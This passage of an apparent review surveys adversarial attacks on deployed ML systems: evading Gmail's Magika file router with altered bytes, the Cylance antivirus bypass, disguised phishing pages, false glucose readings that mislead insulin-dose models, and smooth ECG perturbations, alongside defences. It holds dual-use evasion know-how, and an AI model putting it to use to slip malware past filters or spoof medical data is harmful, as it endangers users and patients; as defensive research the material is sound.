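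Some rules make it difficult to apply the same change to every input. Suppose total bytes must equal connections multiplied by average bytes per connection, and the attack adds two connections to every flow. If the averages stay the same, a flow that averages 300 bytes needs 600 more bytes in total, while one that averages 100 needs 200 more, so no fixed addition to the total works for both.

Their rules must also be differentiable, meaning the attack can calculate how a small change to a feature affects each rule. Many formulas meet this requirement, but whole numbers and categories don't fit it easily. Nishad and colleagues propose a way to learn the rules from data for testers who don't have a list.

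### Discounting unrealistic successes

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a testing tool that runs several attacks and gives less credit to successful ones that move a record far from its original values. It sets a distance threshold based on typical feature values and the number of categorical features. Successes within the threshold get full credit, those at twice the threshold get a tenth, and those farther away get even less.

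Silva and colleagues tested a network intrusion detector that used four features: the bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the connection state. Two attacks that ignored the rules for valid data made the detector label every attacked record benign, but they used absurd values, such as numbers above 200,000 in columns that should contain only 0 or 1. The attacked records had an average distance of 145.6, well above AURORA's threshold of 4.02, so AURORA reduced the attacks' success rate from 100% to 0.14%.

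The adjustment correctly identifies those successes as worthless, but it cannot show what a better attack would have achieved. An attack designed for tabular data, A2PM, reached 84.5% with no reduction. AURORA combines such results into a robustness score from 0 to 100:

| Attacks used | Average over all attacks | Strongest attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Rules ignored | 83 | 73 |
| Rules applied | 65 | 13 |

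A tester who used only the attacks that ignored the rules would have called this detector robust, and Silva and colleagues present the scores of 83 and 73 as a warning against testing this way. The average of 65 is also misleading, because one of the attacks never succeeded, and adding more like it would raise the average without making the detector safer. An attacker would choose the method that works, so 13 is the more relevant score.

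AURORA's checks are narrower than the Luxembourg rules. They test whether each categorical feature has exactly one valid value, and the constrained attacks round numbers where necessary. The extra penalty for invalid categories applies only to records beyond the distance threshold, so an invalid record close to the original still gets full credit. Silva and colleagues leave dependencies between features to future work, so the checks would accept a UDP flow whose connection state is a TCP reset.

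## Gmail: attacking one component of a deployed malware filter

Each attack described so far targeted a single model. A deployed filter usually combines several models with fixed rules, so an error in one model does not necessarily let malware through. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied how much one model's errors matter in Gmail. The researchers worked at Google and Google DeepMind, and the Gmail team gave them permission to test the live service on their own accounts.

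### How a file reaches the wrong scanner

Gmail's most thorough scanners take too much time and computing power to run on every attachment, so it checks files in three stages. A fast scan first looks for signatures, which are patterns found in known malware. If it finds none, one or more routers identify the file's type. The file then goes to a scanner for that type, such as one for PDFs or Windows programs.

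One of the routers is Magika, a neural network that Google released as open source in 2024. It reads 512 bytes each from the start, middle and end of a file, then picks one of 113 file types. In *Magika*, Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) report an average F1 score of 99%. They estimate that Magika sends Microsoft Office scanners several million files a day that older methods would not have sent them. They warn that attackers might use the published model to find small changes that disguise a file's type.

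If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for a Windows program, the PDF scanner never receives the file, and the Windows scanner looks for the wrong signs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the PDF scanner misses 2% of malicious PDFs and the other scanners miss 95% of them. If m is the share of malicious PDFs that go to the wrong scanner, the share that gets through is

m × 95% + (1 − m) × 2%.

With perfect routing, 2% of malicious PDFs get through. If an attacker can misroute 90% of them, 85.7% get through, even though the PDF scanner works as well as before. But if a second check sent every PDF to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output, the figure would stay at 2%.

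The effect of fooling a component therefore depends on how the system connects its parts. In Gmail, fooling the router can remove the need to fool the scanner. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a very different arrangement at Facebook. Its spam defence has four layers, which look for automated behaviour, illegitimate account access, suspicious activity and, last, prohibited content. A spammer has to get past all four and usually can't tell which one blocked a post. A high success rate against the content classifier alone would be a poor guide to how much spam gets through.

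### Evading Magika

Nasr and colleagues tested both white-box and black-box attacks. White-box access was realistic at the time because Gmail used the same parameters that Google had published. They suspected this and sent several files through Gmail to confirm that it behaved like the public version. In the black-box case, the defender keeps some information secret, so the attacker has to query the live system or rely on substitute models.

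The test set contained 1,130 files, ten of each type, from Magika's own test data. Fratantonio and colleagues had built those data from the code-sharing site GitHub and from VirusTotal, leaving out any VirusTotal file that an antivirus engine flagged. Nobody chose these files as malware, so the success rates show how often Magika mislabels files in general. Such files are reasonable for testing a router, but malware may disguise its type in ways that ordinary files do not.

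The attack uses the gradient to find influential bytes, tries new values for them and keeps the change that most increases the model's error. In the first experiment it could change any byte, including those a file needs in order to open. Changing five bytes made Magika mislabel 90% of the files.

The researchers then limited the attack to bytes that can change without affecting how the file works, such as those in comments. They tested seven formats: PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, Linux programs, PNG images and JavaScript. With 13 changed bytes the attack evaded Magika in 90% of cases, and with more changes it always succeeded. The constraints seem to have made the attack only slightly harder, although the two experiments cover different sets of file types. File formats leave far more room for harmless changes than the botnet data, where rules linking hundreds of features often stopped gradient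 attacks completely.

Nasr and colleagues designed the changes to preserve each file's function, which was also a requirement in the Android studies. The only files they confirmed were still malicious after the changes were those in their Gmail demonstration.

### One PDF through the whole pipeline

The evidence that the attack can defeat Gmail as a whole is much more limited. The researchers altered one malicious PDF to fool Magika and conventional file-type tools, removed its ".pdf" extension and sent it through Gmail. The message reached a second account they controlled.

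The attack depended on removing the file extension. Gmail appeared to send any file with a ".pdf" extension to the PDF scanner regardless of how Magika classified it, so fooling Magika would probably not have helped a malicious PDF with its normal name get through. Gmail also blocked files with an ".exe" extension outright. The 90% success rate against Magika is therefore not the share of malicious attachments that would get through Gmail.

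The choice of PDF also makes the result harder to interpret. Nasr and colleagues picked one that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, so that Gmail's signature check would not catch it. Gmail's PDF scanner might have missed it too. They state that Gmail would detect such a file without the adversarial changes, but they report no test of the same PDF with its extension removed and its bytes unaltered. That test would have shown how much of the success came from misrouting.

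A file without an extension is also less useful to an attacker, because the recipient's computer may not open it in the right program. The altered PDF opened normally on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to restore the extension.

### What the number of changed bytes measures

Malware doesn't need to look unchanged to a person, which is the usual reason for limiting changes to a photograph. As Nasr and colleagues point out, it stays malicious as long as it still does its harm. Changing 1,000 bytes in a web page's comments is no more visible to the reader than changing ten. They also estimate that most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 altered bytes among the first 2,048. An attacker would therefore have little reason to stop at 13 or even 50 bytes.

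They use the byte count anyway, because a very low count shows how fragile a model is and because the count gives a common scale for comparing defences. A low count can make a model look more fragile than it is, though, since 13 bytes is a tiny part of a file of several megabytes but about 0.8% of the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads. Nasr and colleagues note that this proportion is similar to those in other adversarial attacks.

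Query counts can mislead in the same way about how much effort an attack took. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which entrants altered ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors. The winning team of two used 320 queries and finished on day 42. The third-placed entrant, working alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The fourth-placed team made 9,982 queries, probably by automating them with little human effort. The winners made the fewest queries, yet they may have spent the most time on their attack.

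### Defending the router

Nasr and colleagues looked for a way to publish one model and deploy another that would resist attacks designed using the published one. The table shows how the standard approaches performed.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrain with a different random start | An attacker with one substitute model succeeded 35% of the time with 10 changed bytes. With more substitutes, the attack came close to white-box success. |
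| Use a different network design | Fewer attacks transferred, but a varied set of substitutes recovered much of the loss. |
| Read different parts of the file | Success fell sharply with one substitute and rose above 90% with many. |
| Adversarial training | The model resisted changes up to the size used in training. Beyond that, attacks succeeded almost every time. |
| Make the public model's gradients differ from the private model's | Success fell at first and recovered as the attacker trained more substitutes. |

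Adversarial training also had the clearest drawback. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when the training examples had up to 10 changed bytes, and to below 90% with 15. A drop of even two percentage points matters for a service that processes hundreds of billions of files a week.

The chosen defence scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It is based on AES, a standard encryption method that works on 16-byte blocks and repeats a set of scrambling steps, called a round, several times. The defence uses only one round because full encryption would hide the patterns the model needs to recognize file types. Identical blocks still produce identical results under the same key, so the model can learn what a scrambled PDF looks like. An attacker without the key can't easily work out how changing the file will affect the scrambled version.

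To test the defense, the researchers trained 512 substitute models with different keys and looked for changes that fooled all of them. Attacks that changed 50 bytes fooled the defended model 20% of the time. Some of those successes may be ordinary errors, since changing many bytes at random also causes mistakes. Nasr and colleagues report that one round of the defense adds less than a microsecond per file and has little effect on accuracy, but that further rounds reduce accuracy significantly.

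The drop in attack success from 90% with 13 bytes to 20% with 50 bytes overstates what the scrambling achieved. The 13-byte attack used the deployed model's exact parameters, while the 50-byte attack used substitute models. Some of the drop came from deploying a model the attacker did not have, as the 35% result for a retrained model shows. An attacker who obtained the key, or who could query the live model enough times, would do better than 20%.

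Google has deployed the defence in Gmail. According to Nasr and colleagues, none of the attacks in the paper still work against the deployed system.

### Publishing the model

The study illustrates the risk of publishing a security model's parameters. Because Gmail ran the public version of Magika, an attacker could prepare a file privately and know how Magika would classify it before sending it. The published code and training method also make it easier to build substitute models when the deployed parameters are secret.

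Nasr and colleagues still favour openness. They argue that publication let outside researchers study a realistic system and develop better defences, and that pairing a public model with a defended private one removes the attacker's advantage. Their results support the second claim for the transfer attacks they tried, but they do not claim to stop all attacks that transfer from unrelated models. They published the defence code but withheld the attack code.

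This follows the cryptographic principle that the method can be public as long as the key stays secret. Apruzzese and colleagues discuss a related distinction with a reviewer of their paper. The reviewer accepted defences designed for attackers who have only query access, but objected to defences that work only because nobody knows what the defender is doing. The Gmail defence does not rely on that kind of secrecy, but it still needs testing against attackers who send queries.

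Google has continued to publish Magika. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (November 2025) describes a version that recognizes more than 200 file types, and it reports that Magika is downloaded over a million times a month.

### What attackers do in practice

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers usually have easier options than calculating gradients. For evidence, they examined a commercial phishing detector that combines several image classifiers, including ones that recognize company logos and login forms. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. Among those that imitated the 40 most targeted domains, it flagged 9,174 as uncertain. Two researchers manually checked about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

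The tactics on those 100 pages were simple, and none required any knowledge of the model. The phishers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and used cropping on 20. Another 16 pages left out the company's name. Some pages combined several tactics.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that attackers used gradients, because a finished page rarely reveals how someone made it. The sample also contains only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it excludes any page that the detector confidently accepted as legitimate. The study is good evidence that simple tactics are common and sometimes work, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are absent.

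*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a later paper on network intrusion detectors, still relies on this absence of evidence. It cites Apruzzese and others for the point that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a detector, and adds that such attackers lack access to the model and can't freely query it.

Security companies also have economic reasons to give gradient attacks a low priority. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued that the costly part of an attack is building a tool that produces varied malware without a recognizable trace. Berlin expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if criminals used them on a large scale.

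### The Cylance bypass

In 2019, researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber evaded a commercial antivirus product without needing a gradient attack. The product, CylancePROTECT, used a neural network to classify programs on customers' computers. The researchers took apart its engine and model and found a strong bias in favour of a particular video game. Adding text from the game to the end of a malicious file was often enough to make the product classify the file as benign. SC Media attributed the bias to Cylance's decision to whitelist some of the game's programs, perhaps to avoid false alarms.

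The researchers reported a 100% success rate on ten leading malware samples and close to 90% on a larger set of 384, according to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. CERT Coordination Center's vulnerability notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), gives the reported rate as about 85%, while Cylance's internal tests found 50%. The notice concludes that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

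Once experts had found the weakness, reusing it took almost no expertise. Three days after the disclosure, Cylance released a patch that added checks for tampering, made the model less dependent on any one group of features and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still use similar tricks on the remaining features.

The Cylance case shows that a skilled attacker can learn a great deal about a private model when the product runs on the attacker's own computer. Security researchers found the bypass, so the case is not evidence that criminals were studying the model.

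### When a gradient-based test is a fair proxy

A successful gradient attack proves that a harmful input exists within the limits of the test. Attackers may find that input, or a similar one, without using gradients. Nasr and colleagues suggest that an attacker could replace their gradient calculations with random changes, keeping whichever change worked best. This seems plausible for Magika, since only a few bytes have to change and anyone can run the public model without limit.

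A failed gradient attack is much less reassuring, because simple tactics often fall outside the perturbation budget. Blurring a logo changes many pixels, and the Cylance bypass added a list of text strings. A phishing detector could withstand every small pixel change and still fail when the logo disappears. The test is a better proxy when it allows the changes attackers actually make, even large ones.

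How well a white-box test simulates a real attack also depends on the attacker's access to the model. Such a test directly simulated the threat to Magika, and it would have come close for Cylance, where the researchers had the product to dissect. It fits the commercial phishing detector less well, because a phisher learns the result only by subscribing to the product and waiting for the page to appear on a blocklist. White-box results for a detector like that don't estimate how often phishers will succeed.

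Even a well-chosen test of one model can miss weaknesses elsewhere in the product. If whitelisting caused Cylance's bias, testing the neural network without it might not have revealed the bias. The CERT Coordination Center recommended that developers test their models with standard adversarial toolkits and also keep signatures, rules and other conventional defences.

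## Blood glucose management: false readings within physiological limits

In the Gmail attack, one component's mistake sent the file to the wrong scanner. Systems that help people with diabetes manage insulin also pass data from one component to the next, so a false reading at the start can lead to a wrong dose at the end. Unlike the single-row patient records described earlier, glucose data arrive every few minutes, so testers can also check whether a whole sequence of readings is physiologically possible.

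### From sensor to insulin dose

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body absorb glucose from the blood, so they have to inject it. Dosing errors can be fatal, within days if they take too little and within hours if they take too much.

Many patients wear a continuous glucose monitor, which has a small sensor under the skin and sends readings to a phone app over Bluetooth. The app forwards them to a server, along with data such as meals and recent insulin doses. A model on the server predicts the patient's glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead, and the system uses the prediction to recommend a dose. The patient then injects the insulin, or a pump delivers it.

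The model predicts blood glucose in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and thresholds turn that prediction into a category. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) treats values below about 70 to 80 as low. It treats values as high above 125 if the patient has been fasting, or above 180 two hours after a meal.

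A change of category is a crude measure of harm. When the prediction for a fasting patient moves from 124 to 126 mg/dL, the category changes but the right dose hardly does. A move from 190 to 350 leaves the category the same, yet a dose based on the new prediction may be far too large. As an invented example, suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL and the target is 110. A prediction of 190 would then lead to a dose of (190 − 110) ÷ 50 = 1.6 units. If the patient's glucose is really 90 and steady, that dose would push it far below 70.

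### Feeding the model false high readings

Elnawawy and colleagues based their test on Dreamed Advisor Pro, a diabetes app authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The app's maker doesn't disclose its model, so they instead attacked a published neural network designed for sequences of data. The commercial app may behave differently.

The data came from six patients in the public OhioT1DM dataset. Each patient contributed eight weeks of readings at five-minute intervals, about 10,000 for training and 2,500 for testing. There were seven models, one for each patient and one trained on all six patients' data. Without an attack, their average error was about 18 mg/dL.

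In the threat model, the attacker exploits a weakness in the wireless link to change the glucose readings on their way to the phone. The attacker can read the other data on the phone but can't change them, and doesn't know the model's parameters. The attacker wants to make the model predict high glucose for a patient whose glucose is normal or low.

The false readings came from the Universal Robustness Evaluation Toolkit (URET), a testing tool that works on many kinds of data. A tester gives URET a real input, a list of permitted changes and any constraints, and it searches for a sequence of changes that makes the model give the wrong output. In this test, URET could change only the sensor readings, and the new values had to lie between 125 and 499 for a fasting patient or between 180 and 499 after a meal, where 499 was the highest reading in the dataset. Another constraint kept the readings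 consistent with a feature that marks missing values, so the model would not treat a gap as a reading of zero.

The table gives the share of cases in which the attack made the model predict high glucose, for the patients who were hardest and easiest to attack.

| True glucose | Situation | Hardest patient | Easiest patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fasting | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal | After a meal | 44.2% | 97.9% |
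| Low | Fasting | 72.4% | 100% |
| Low | After a meal | 28.0% | 100% |

The lower limit for fasting readings, 125, is the threshold for "high" rather than the lowest level a body can produce, so every false reading was already at or above that threshold. A good model that receives high readings should usually predict high glucose. These rates therefore show mainly that false readings carry through the chain, and a more accurate model might be just as easy to mislead.

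The limits also apply to each reading separately. Elnawawy and colleagues describe no limit on how fast glucose can change, so a reading of 90 could apparently become 200 five minutes later. They warn of a potentially fatal overdose, which is plausible, but they studied only the prediction and did not calculate insulin doses or simulate a patient's response. They note that nobody has reported a real attack on such a system.

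### The review of 20 authorised devices

The same study reviewed 20 of the 521 medical products with machine learning that the FDA had authorised by late 2022. For each product, the researchers looked for published attacks on its type of model and for known security flaws in the equipment that supplies its data. They worked from public documents and did not attack any of the products.

For nine of the 20 products, the researchers found a known flaw in compatible equipment, such as a camera, a scanner or the computer attached to it. Seven products used no equipment from other companies, and they found no flaws for the remaining four. The researchers judged that a wrong output from eight of the products could be fatal. They found no sign that the manufacturers of 11 products had followed a guideline for assessing security risks.

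IDx-DR is a software product that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Its developers had assessed the security of the software but not that of a compatible camera, which came with a computer running Windows 7. An attacker who controlled that computer could alter the images before the software received them.

The review is better evidence of gaps in testing than of weaknesses in particular products. Elnawawy and colleagues had to guess the type of model in six cases, and a published attack on one model doesn't prove that a similar model in a medical device is vulnerable.

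### What limits on single readings miss

*Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (Niu and Lam, 2025), a review of 76 papers, reports that commercial pumps have preset minimum and maximum doses, and that some systems suspend insulin when glucose falls below a threshold. These limits stop extreme values, but a false reading of 190 is well within the normal range for people with diabetes.

A check on the rate of change would catch some of these readings. If a sensor reports 92, 95 and then 190 at five-minute intervals, the jump is implausible even though each value is possible. Niu and Lam recommend methods that look for such breaks in a sequence. These methods work less well when false readings drift gradually from the true values. The review also cites an experiment with a dosing algorithm in which errors of about 1 mg/dL, too small for any check on single readings to detect, caused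 serious harm over time.

Other signals can help detect false readings. If glucose appears to climb for two hours while the patient has plenty of active insulin and has recorded no meal, the readings may be wrong. But the patient may have eaten without recording it. Sensors also make errors when there is no attack, for example when a patient lies on one during sleep.

Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022), in *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, used links between signals to check the insulin dose instead of the glucose reading. Their safety monitor tracks the glucose level, whether it is rising or falling, and whether the amount of active insulin is rising or falling. One rule prohibits increasing insulin when glucose is below its target and still falling. Another requires insulin to stop when glucose is below 70.

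They compared the rules with neural networks on simulated patients, using two simulators. The rules alone were right 87% of the time on one simulator and only 61% on the other, while the best networks reached 98% and 99%. But the networks were easy to fool. In one example, the one-step gradient attack changed a network's output from "unsafe", with 93.39% confidence, to "safe", with 99.98% confidence. Training the networks with a penalty for outputs that contradicted the rules reduced the number of changed outputs by up to 54.2% on average.

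The one-step attack changes each input separately, so some of the altered records may have combined glucose and insulin values that could not occur together. The experiment still illustrates how false readings that mislead a system can also mislead a safety monitor that reads the same data.

Patients also differ, which makes it hard to set one rule for all of them. One person in the OhioT1DM data often had readings above 130 with no attack. A detector that flagged such readings would constantly interrupt that patient, and one that accepted them would miss many false readings for everyone else.

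### Training a detector on selected patients

An anomaly detector can check each reading before the prediction model uses it. Developers usually train these detectors on genuine data from every available patient. In *Learning from the Good Ones*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025) suspected that data from patients with erratic glucose made the detectors accept too many false readings, so they tried training without it.

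They first ran the URET attack on all 12 people in the full OhioT1DM dataset and gave each moment a risk score:

risk = S × (prediction from true readings − prediction from false readings)².

The weight S reflects how dangerous the mistake is. It is 64 when low glucose looks high and 32 when normal glucose looks high. If an attack moves a prediction from 90 to 210, the score is 32 × 120² = 460,800. The researchers chose the weights themselves because they had no access to medical specialists.

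They then grouped patients whose scores followed similar patterns over time. Three of the 12 formed the "less vulnerable" group. Two of these three had the highest ratios of normal to abnormal glucose readings, so false high readings stood out more clearly against their data.

Recall is the share of attacked readings that a detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged readings that were attacked. The table shows how both changed when the researchers trained each detector on the three selected patients instead of all 12. The kNN detector compares a reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data, the one-class SVM draws a boundary around normal data, and MAD-GAN is a neural network that learns patterns over time.

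| Detector | Relative change in recall | Relative change in precision |
|---|---|---|
| kNN | +27.5% | −5% |
| One-class SVM | +16.8% | +7.5% |
| MAD-GAN | None (already 100%) | Little or none |

The results are encouraging but come from 12 people and one attack. MAD-GAN detected every attacked reading with either training set, so selecting patients only reduced the amount of data used to train it.

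### ROAST on glucose, mortality and sepsis data

*ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to two large collections of intensive-care records. One model predicts death, and the other predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The attacker can change only the pacemaker rate in the first model's input data and only the heart rate in the second's.

ROAST also adds attacked readings from the less vulnerable patients to the detector's training data. Its risk score measures how far the attack moved the reading, with weights calculated from the data instead of chosen by hand. ROAST selected the same three glucose patients as before.

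Compared with training on everyone's genuine data, ROAST raised recall by an average of 16.2% in black-box tests with URET and 3.93% in white-box tests with the one-step gradient attack. These increases are relative, so a detector that had caught 50% of attacked readings would catch 58.1% after a 16.2% increase.

The black-box average, which covers nine pairings of detector and dataset, also depends heavily on one result, an 89.8% rise in the one-class SVM's recall on the mortality data. If 16.2% is the unweighted average of the nine, the other eight average about 7%.

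That large gain came from an unusually easy detection problem. The highest genuine pacemaker rate in the mortality data was 130 beats per minute, and the researchers limited the false rates to between 150 and 200. A rule that flagged anything above 130 would have caught every false rate without flagging any genuine ones. The glucose limits made detection harder, because many genuine readings are also above 125 or 180.

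Precision held up in eight of the nine black-box pairings and fell from about 59% to 57% in the other, kNN on glucose. In the white-box tests, kNN's precision fell from 60% to 39%, or from about two false alarms for every three true ones to about three for every two. The other two detectors kept their precision, which was 99.96% for MAD-GAN but only about 54% for the one-class SVM.

Leaving most patients out of training could have weakened their protection. Elnawawy and colleagues checked for this and found that, averaged over the three datasets, four attacks and five detectors, recall for the more vulnerable patients rose from 65% to 71%, close to the 72% for the less vulnerable group. The detector could still have become worse for some individual patients, which an average would not show.

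The gain from selecting patients also disappeared against PGD, the stronger gradient attack. Average recall was 62% with ROAST and 65% for detectors trained on all patients with attacked readings included.

A more serious limitation is that none of the attackers knew about the detector. Each attack tried only to change the model's prediction, not to make the false readings look normal to the detector. An adaptive attack would do both, and the researchers acknowledge that it could reduce recall. Even in the white-box tests, where the attacker had access to the prediction model's parameters, the attack ignored the detector. ROAST's recall figures may therefore be much too high for an attacker who knows that a detector is present.

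### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a detector with good recall may be impractical if real attacks are very rare. Suppose it checks 100,000 readings, of which 10 are false readings from an attacker. If it has 90% recall and wrongly flags 1% of genuine readings, it would catch about 9 of the false readings and flag about 1,000 genuine ones.

- It catches 10 × 90% = 9 of the attacked readings.
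- It also flags 99,990 × 1%, or about 1,000, of the genuine ones.

Only 9 of about 1,009 alarms are real, a precision of 0.9%. At one reading every five minutes, 100,000 readings cover one patient for about 347 days. That patient would get nearly three false alarms a day, and most people would soon start to ignore the alarms.

The same detector would have a precision of 98.9% in a test in which half the readings were attacked, since it would catch 45,000 of 50,000 attacked readings and wrongly flag 500 of 50,000 genuine ones. Precision in a test with many attacks is therefore a poor guide to precision in a system that is rarely attacked. The false-positive rate, the share of genuine readings that the detector flags, changes much less between the test and deployment.

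Reducing false positives matters more than raising recall. Halving the false-positive rate would remove about 500 false alarms, while raising recall from 90% to 100% would catch only one more attacked reading. At 90% recall, for half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only 9 of the 99,990 genuine readings, a rate of about 0.009%.

The detectors in the ROAST experiments probably have false-positive rates far higher than 1%. Several flag any reading that scores above the median of the training data. If the training data are all genuine, this threshold flags about half of them. ROAST mixes in an equal number of attacked readings, which should help the median separate the two groups, but kNN's precision of 39% suggests that many genuine readings still score above it.

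A system could wait for several suspicious readings in a row before raising an alarm. This would remove isolated errors, but exercise or an unrecorded meal can make genuine readings look unusual for an hour or more. Niu and Lam warn that models based only on a patient's past data are prone to false alarms because routines and physical condition change.

### Limiting the dose instead

*GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated insulin delivery system that limits how much insulin a prediction model can deliver, so the system doesn't need to detect that the model is wrong or malicious.

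Every five minutes, GlucOS calculates one insulin dose with a prediction model designed to anticipate meals and another with a simple formula that uses only current glucose and the insulin already delivered. It normally follows the model, but it limits how much the model's doses over the past three hours can exceed the formula's. The limit is three hours' worth of background insulin, the amount a person needs even without eating.

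Suppose a patient needs one unit of background insulin an hour, so the limit is three units. If the model is already 2.5 units ahead of the formula and asks for two units more than the formula would give, GlucOS allows only another 0.5. If the expected meal never comes, the glucose the body keeps producing should use up the extra insulin over the next three hours.

The researchers tested the limit on 21 simulated patients, using a malicious model that output ten times the correct dose. The table shows the average share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The American Diabetes Association recommends at least 70%.

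| Dosing method | Time in range |
|---|---|
| Good prediction model, no limit | 88.44% |
| Malicious model, no limit | 0% |
| Malicious model, with the limit | 78.22% |

Without the limit, the simulated patients spent all their time with dangerously low glucose, but with it they stayed above the recommended level on average. The limit only slightly reduced the benefit of a good model. But low glucose is the most urgent danger, and the researchers aimed to keep it below 4% of the time. For the limited malicious model, they report time in range but not how much of the remaining time was spent too low.

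Seven people used GlucOS, but only one used it to deliver insulin. In a week with the prediction model, that person's glucose was in range 97.2% of the time, compared with 96.3% before, and never fell below 70 mg/dL. GlucOS overrode the model's dose 27.1% of the time, using the simple formula's dose instead. The other six used only its alerts, which warn of low glucose about 15 minutes ahead. Over two months, their average time with low glucose fell from 2.7% to 1.6%. The study had no control group. None of the seven faced an attack, so the evidence that GlucOS withstands a malicious model comes entirely from simulation.

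GlucOS also suspends insulin when glucose is falling at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than it predicts. For the person using the full system, this check was triggered 9.0% of the time over 90 days. In the week the researchers reviewed in detail, exercise caused all five of the longer episodes. Alarms that frequent would be unbearable, but a short pause in insulin is usually safe and needs no action from the patient. The system hands control to the patient only if the mismatch lasts more than two hours, which never happened in those 90 days.

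All of this protection depends on accurate glucose readings. Venugopalan and colleagues explicitly exclude tampering with the sensor or its communications, but the 2024 attack assumes it. If an attacker replaced normal readings with high ones, the simple formula would also recommend more insulin, and the limit would rise with it. The check for falling glucose might not help, because the false readings could hide the fall. A pump's preset maximum dose would still apply, since it doesn't depend on the sensor. But Niu and Lam point out that a dose within general safety limits can harm a particular patient at a particular time.

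## Electrocardiograms and medical images: which disturbances are plausible

Testers can check glucose readings against limits on their level and rate of change. There is no such short list of rules for an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. An ECG can contain hundreds of voltage measurements a second, and doctors judge it mainly by its shape. A realistic attack therefore has to produce a recording that still looks as if it came from a heart and a working ECG machine.

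### Smoothing an attack on a heart trace

Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, attacked a neural network that sorts ECGs into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise. *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2020 as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*. They used 8,528 recordings from a public competition, each 9 to 60 seconds long. The network classified about 88% of the test recordings correctly.

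Because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, it can push neighbouring measurements in opposite directions, which leaves square-edged ripples that no heart produces. Han and colleagues removed the ripples by replacing each value of the perturbation with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, which cancels rapid alternation but preserves slow drifts. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, for example, the middle value of +10, −10, +10 becomes 0, while the middle value of +10, +10, +10 stays at 10.

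If θ is the raw perturbation, the altered trace is

x′ = x + average of (θ ∗ K₁), …, (θ ∗ K₅),

where ∗ means this sliding average and the five sets of weights K span 5 to 19 measurements. Smoothing a finished PGD attack could wash out its effect. Han and colleagues instead ran PGD on θ and measured the network's error after the smoothing, so the search favoured changes that survive it. Constraint-aware attacks on tables build their rules into the search for the same reason.

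The smooth attack changed the network's answer on 74% of the test ECGs it had classified correctly. When the researchers added random noise to the altered traces and smoothed the result, the network still failed on 87.6% of the ECGs they had successfully attacked, so such traces are not rare.

Two clinicians then compared 250 altered ECGs with the originals and, on average, gave 246.5 pairs (98.6%) the same diagnosis, so the alterations had almost never changed the correct label. When they tried to tell real traces from altered ones in 100 pairs for each attack, they succeeded 95% of the time with ordinary PGD and 62% with the smooth attack. Guessing would give 50%. The paper calls the smooth examples indistinguishable from real ones, which slightly overstates this result.

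A doctor may also notice a disturbance and consider it unimportant. In *ECGadv* (2019), three cardiologists gave altered traces the same labels as the originals and attributed the small disturbances to instrument noise. They were reading the intervals between peaks, and most of the changes were in the valleys.

Smoothness is still only a rough guide to whether a disturbance is physiologically plausible. Because direct changes to the ECG signal are often implausible, *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) alters a compressed representation of the signal and uses a decoder to turn it back into a trace. The resulting traces depend on patterns the decoder has learned, which may not cover every real patient.

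All of these attacks edit a digital recording. According to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), Han's team acknowledged that a hacker would find this difficult with data from a real device. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) tested a hardware attack on the measured signal, and the added noise was noticeable enough to make a specialist suspicious.

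### Defences tested against smooth attacks

Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, trained groups of networks to rely on different features, partly by giving each network different frequencies of the signal. An attack that fools one network should then be less likely to fool the others in the same way, and when they disagree, the trace can be sent to a doctor. They tested the groups against white-box PGD and smooth attacks. The table gives accuracy on the competition data under the smooth attack, for which Han and colleagues used a budget of 10.

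| Budget | Ordinary group | Diversified group | Adversarially trained group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.8% | 85.6% | 83.4% |
| 10 | 68.9% | 67.1% | 79.5% |
| 50 | 3.3% | 3.9% | 59.2% |

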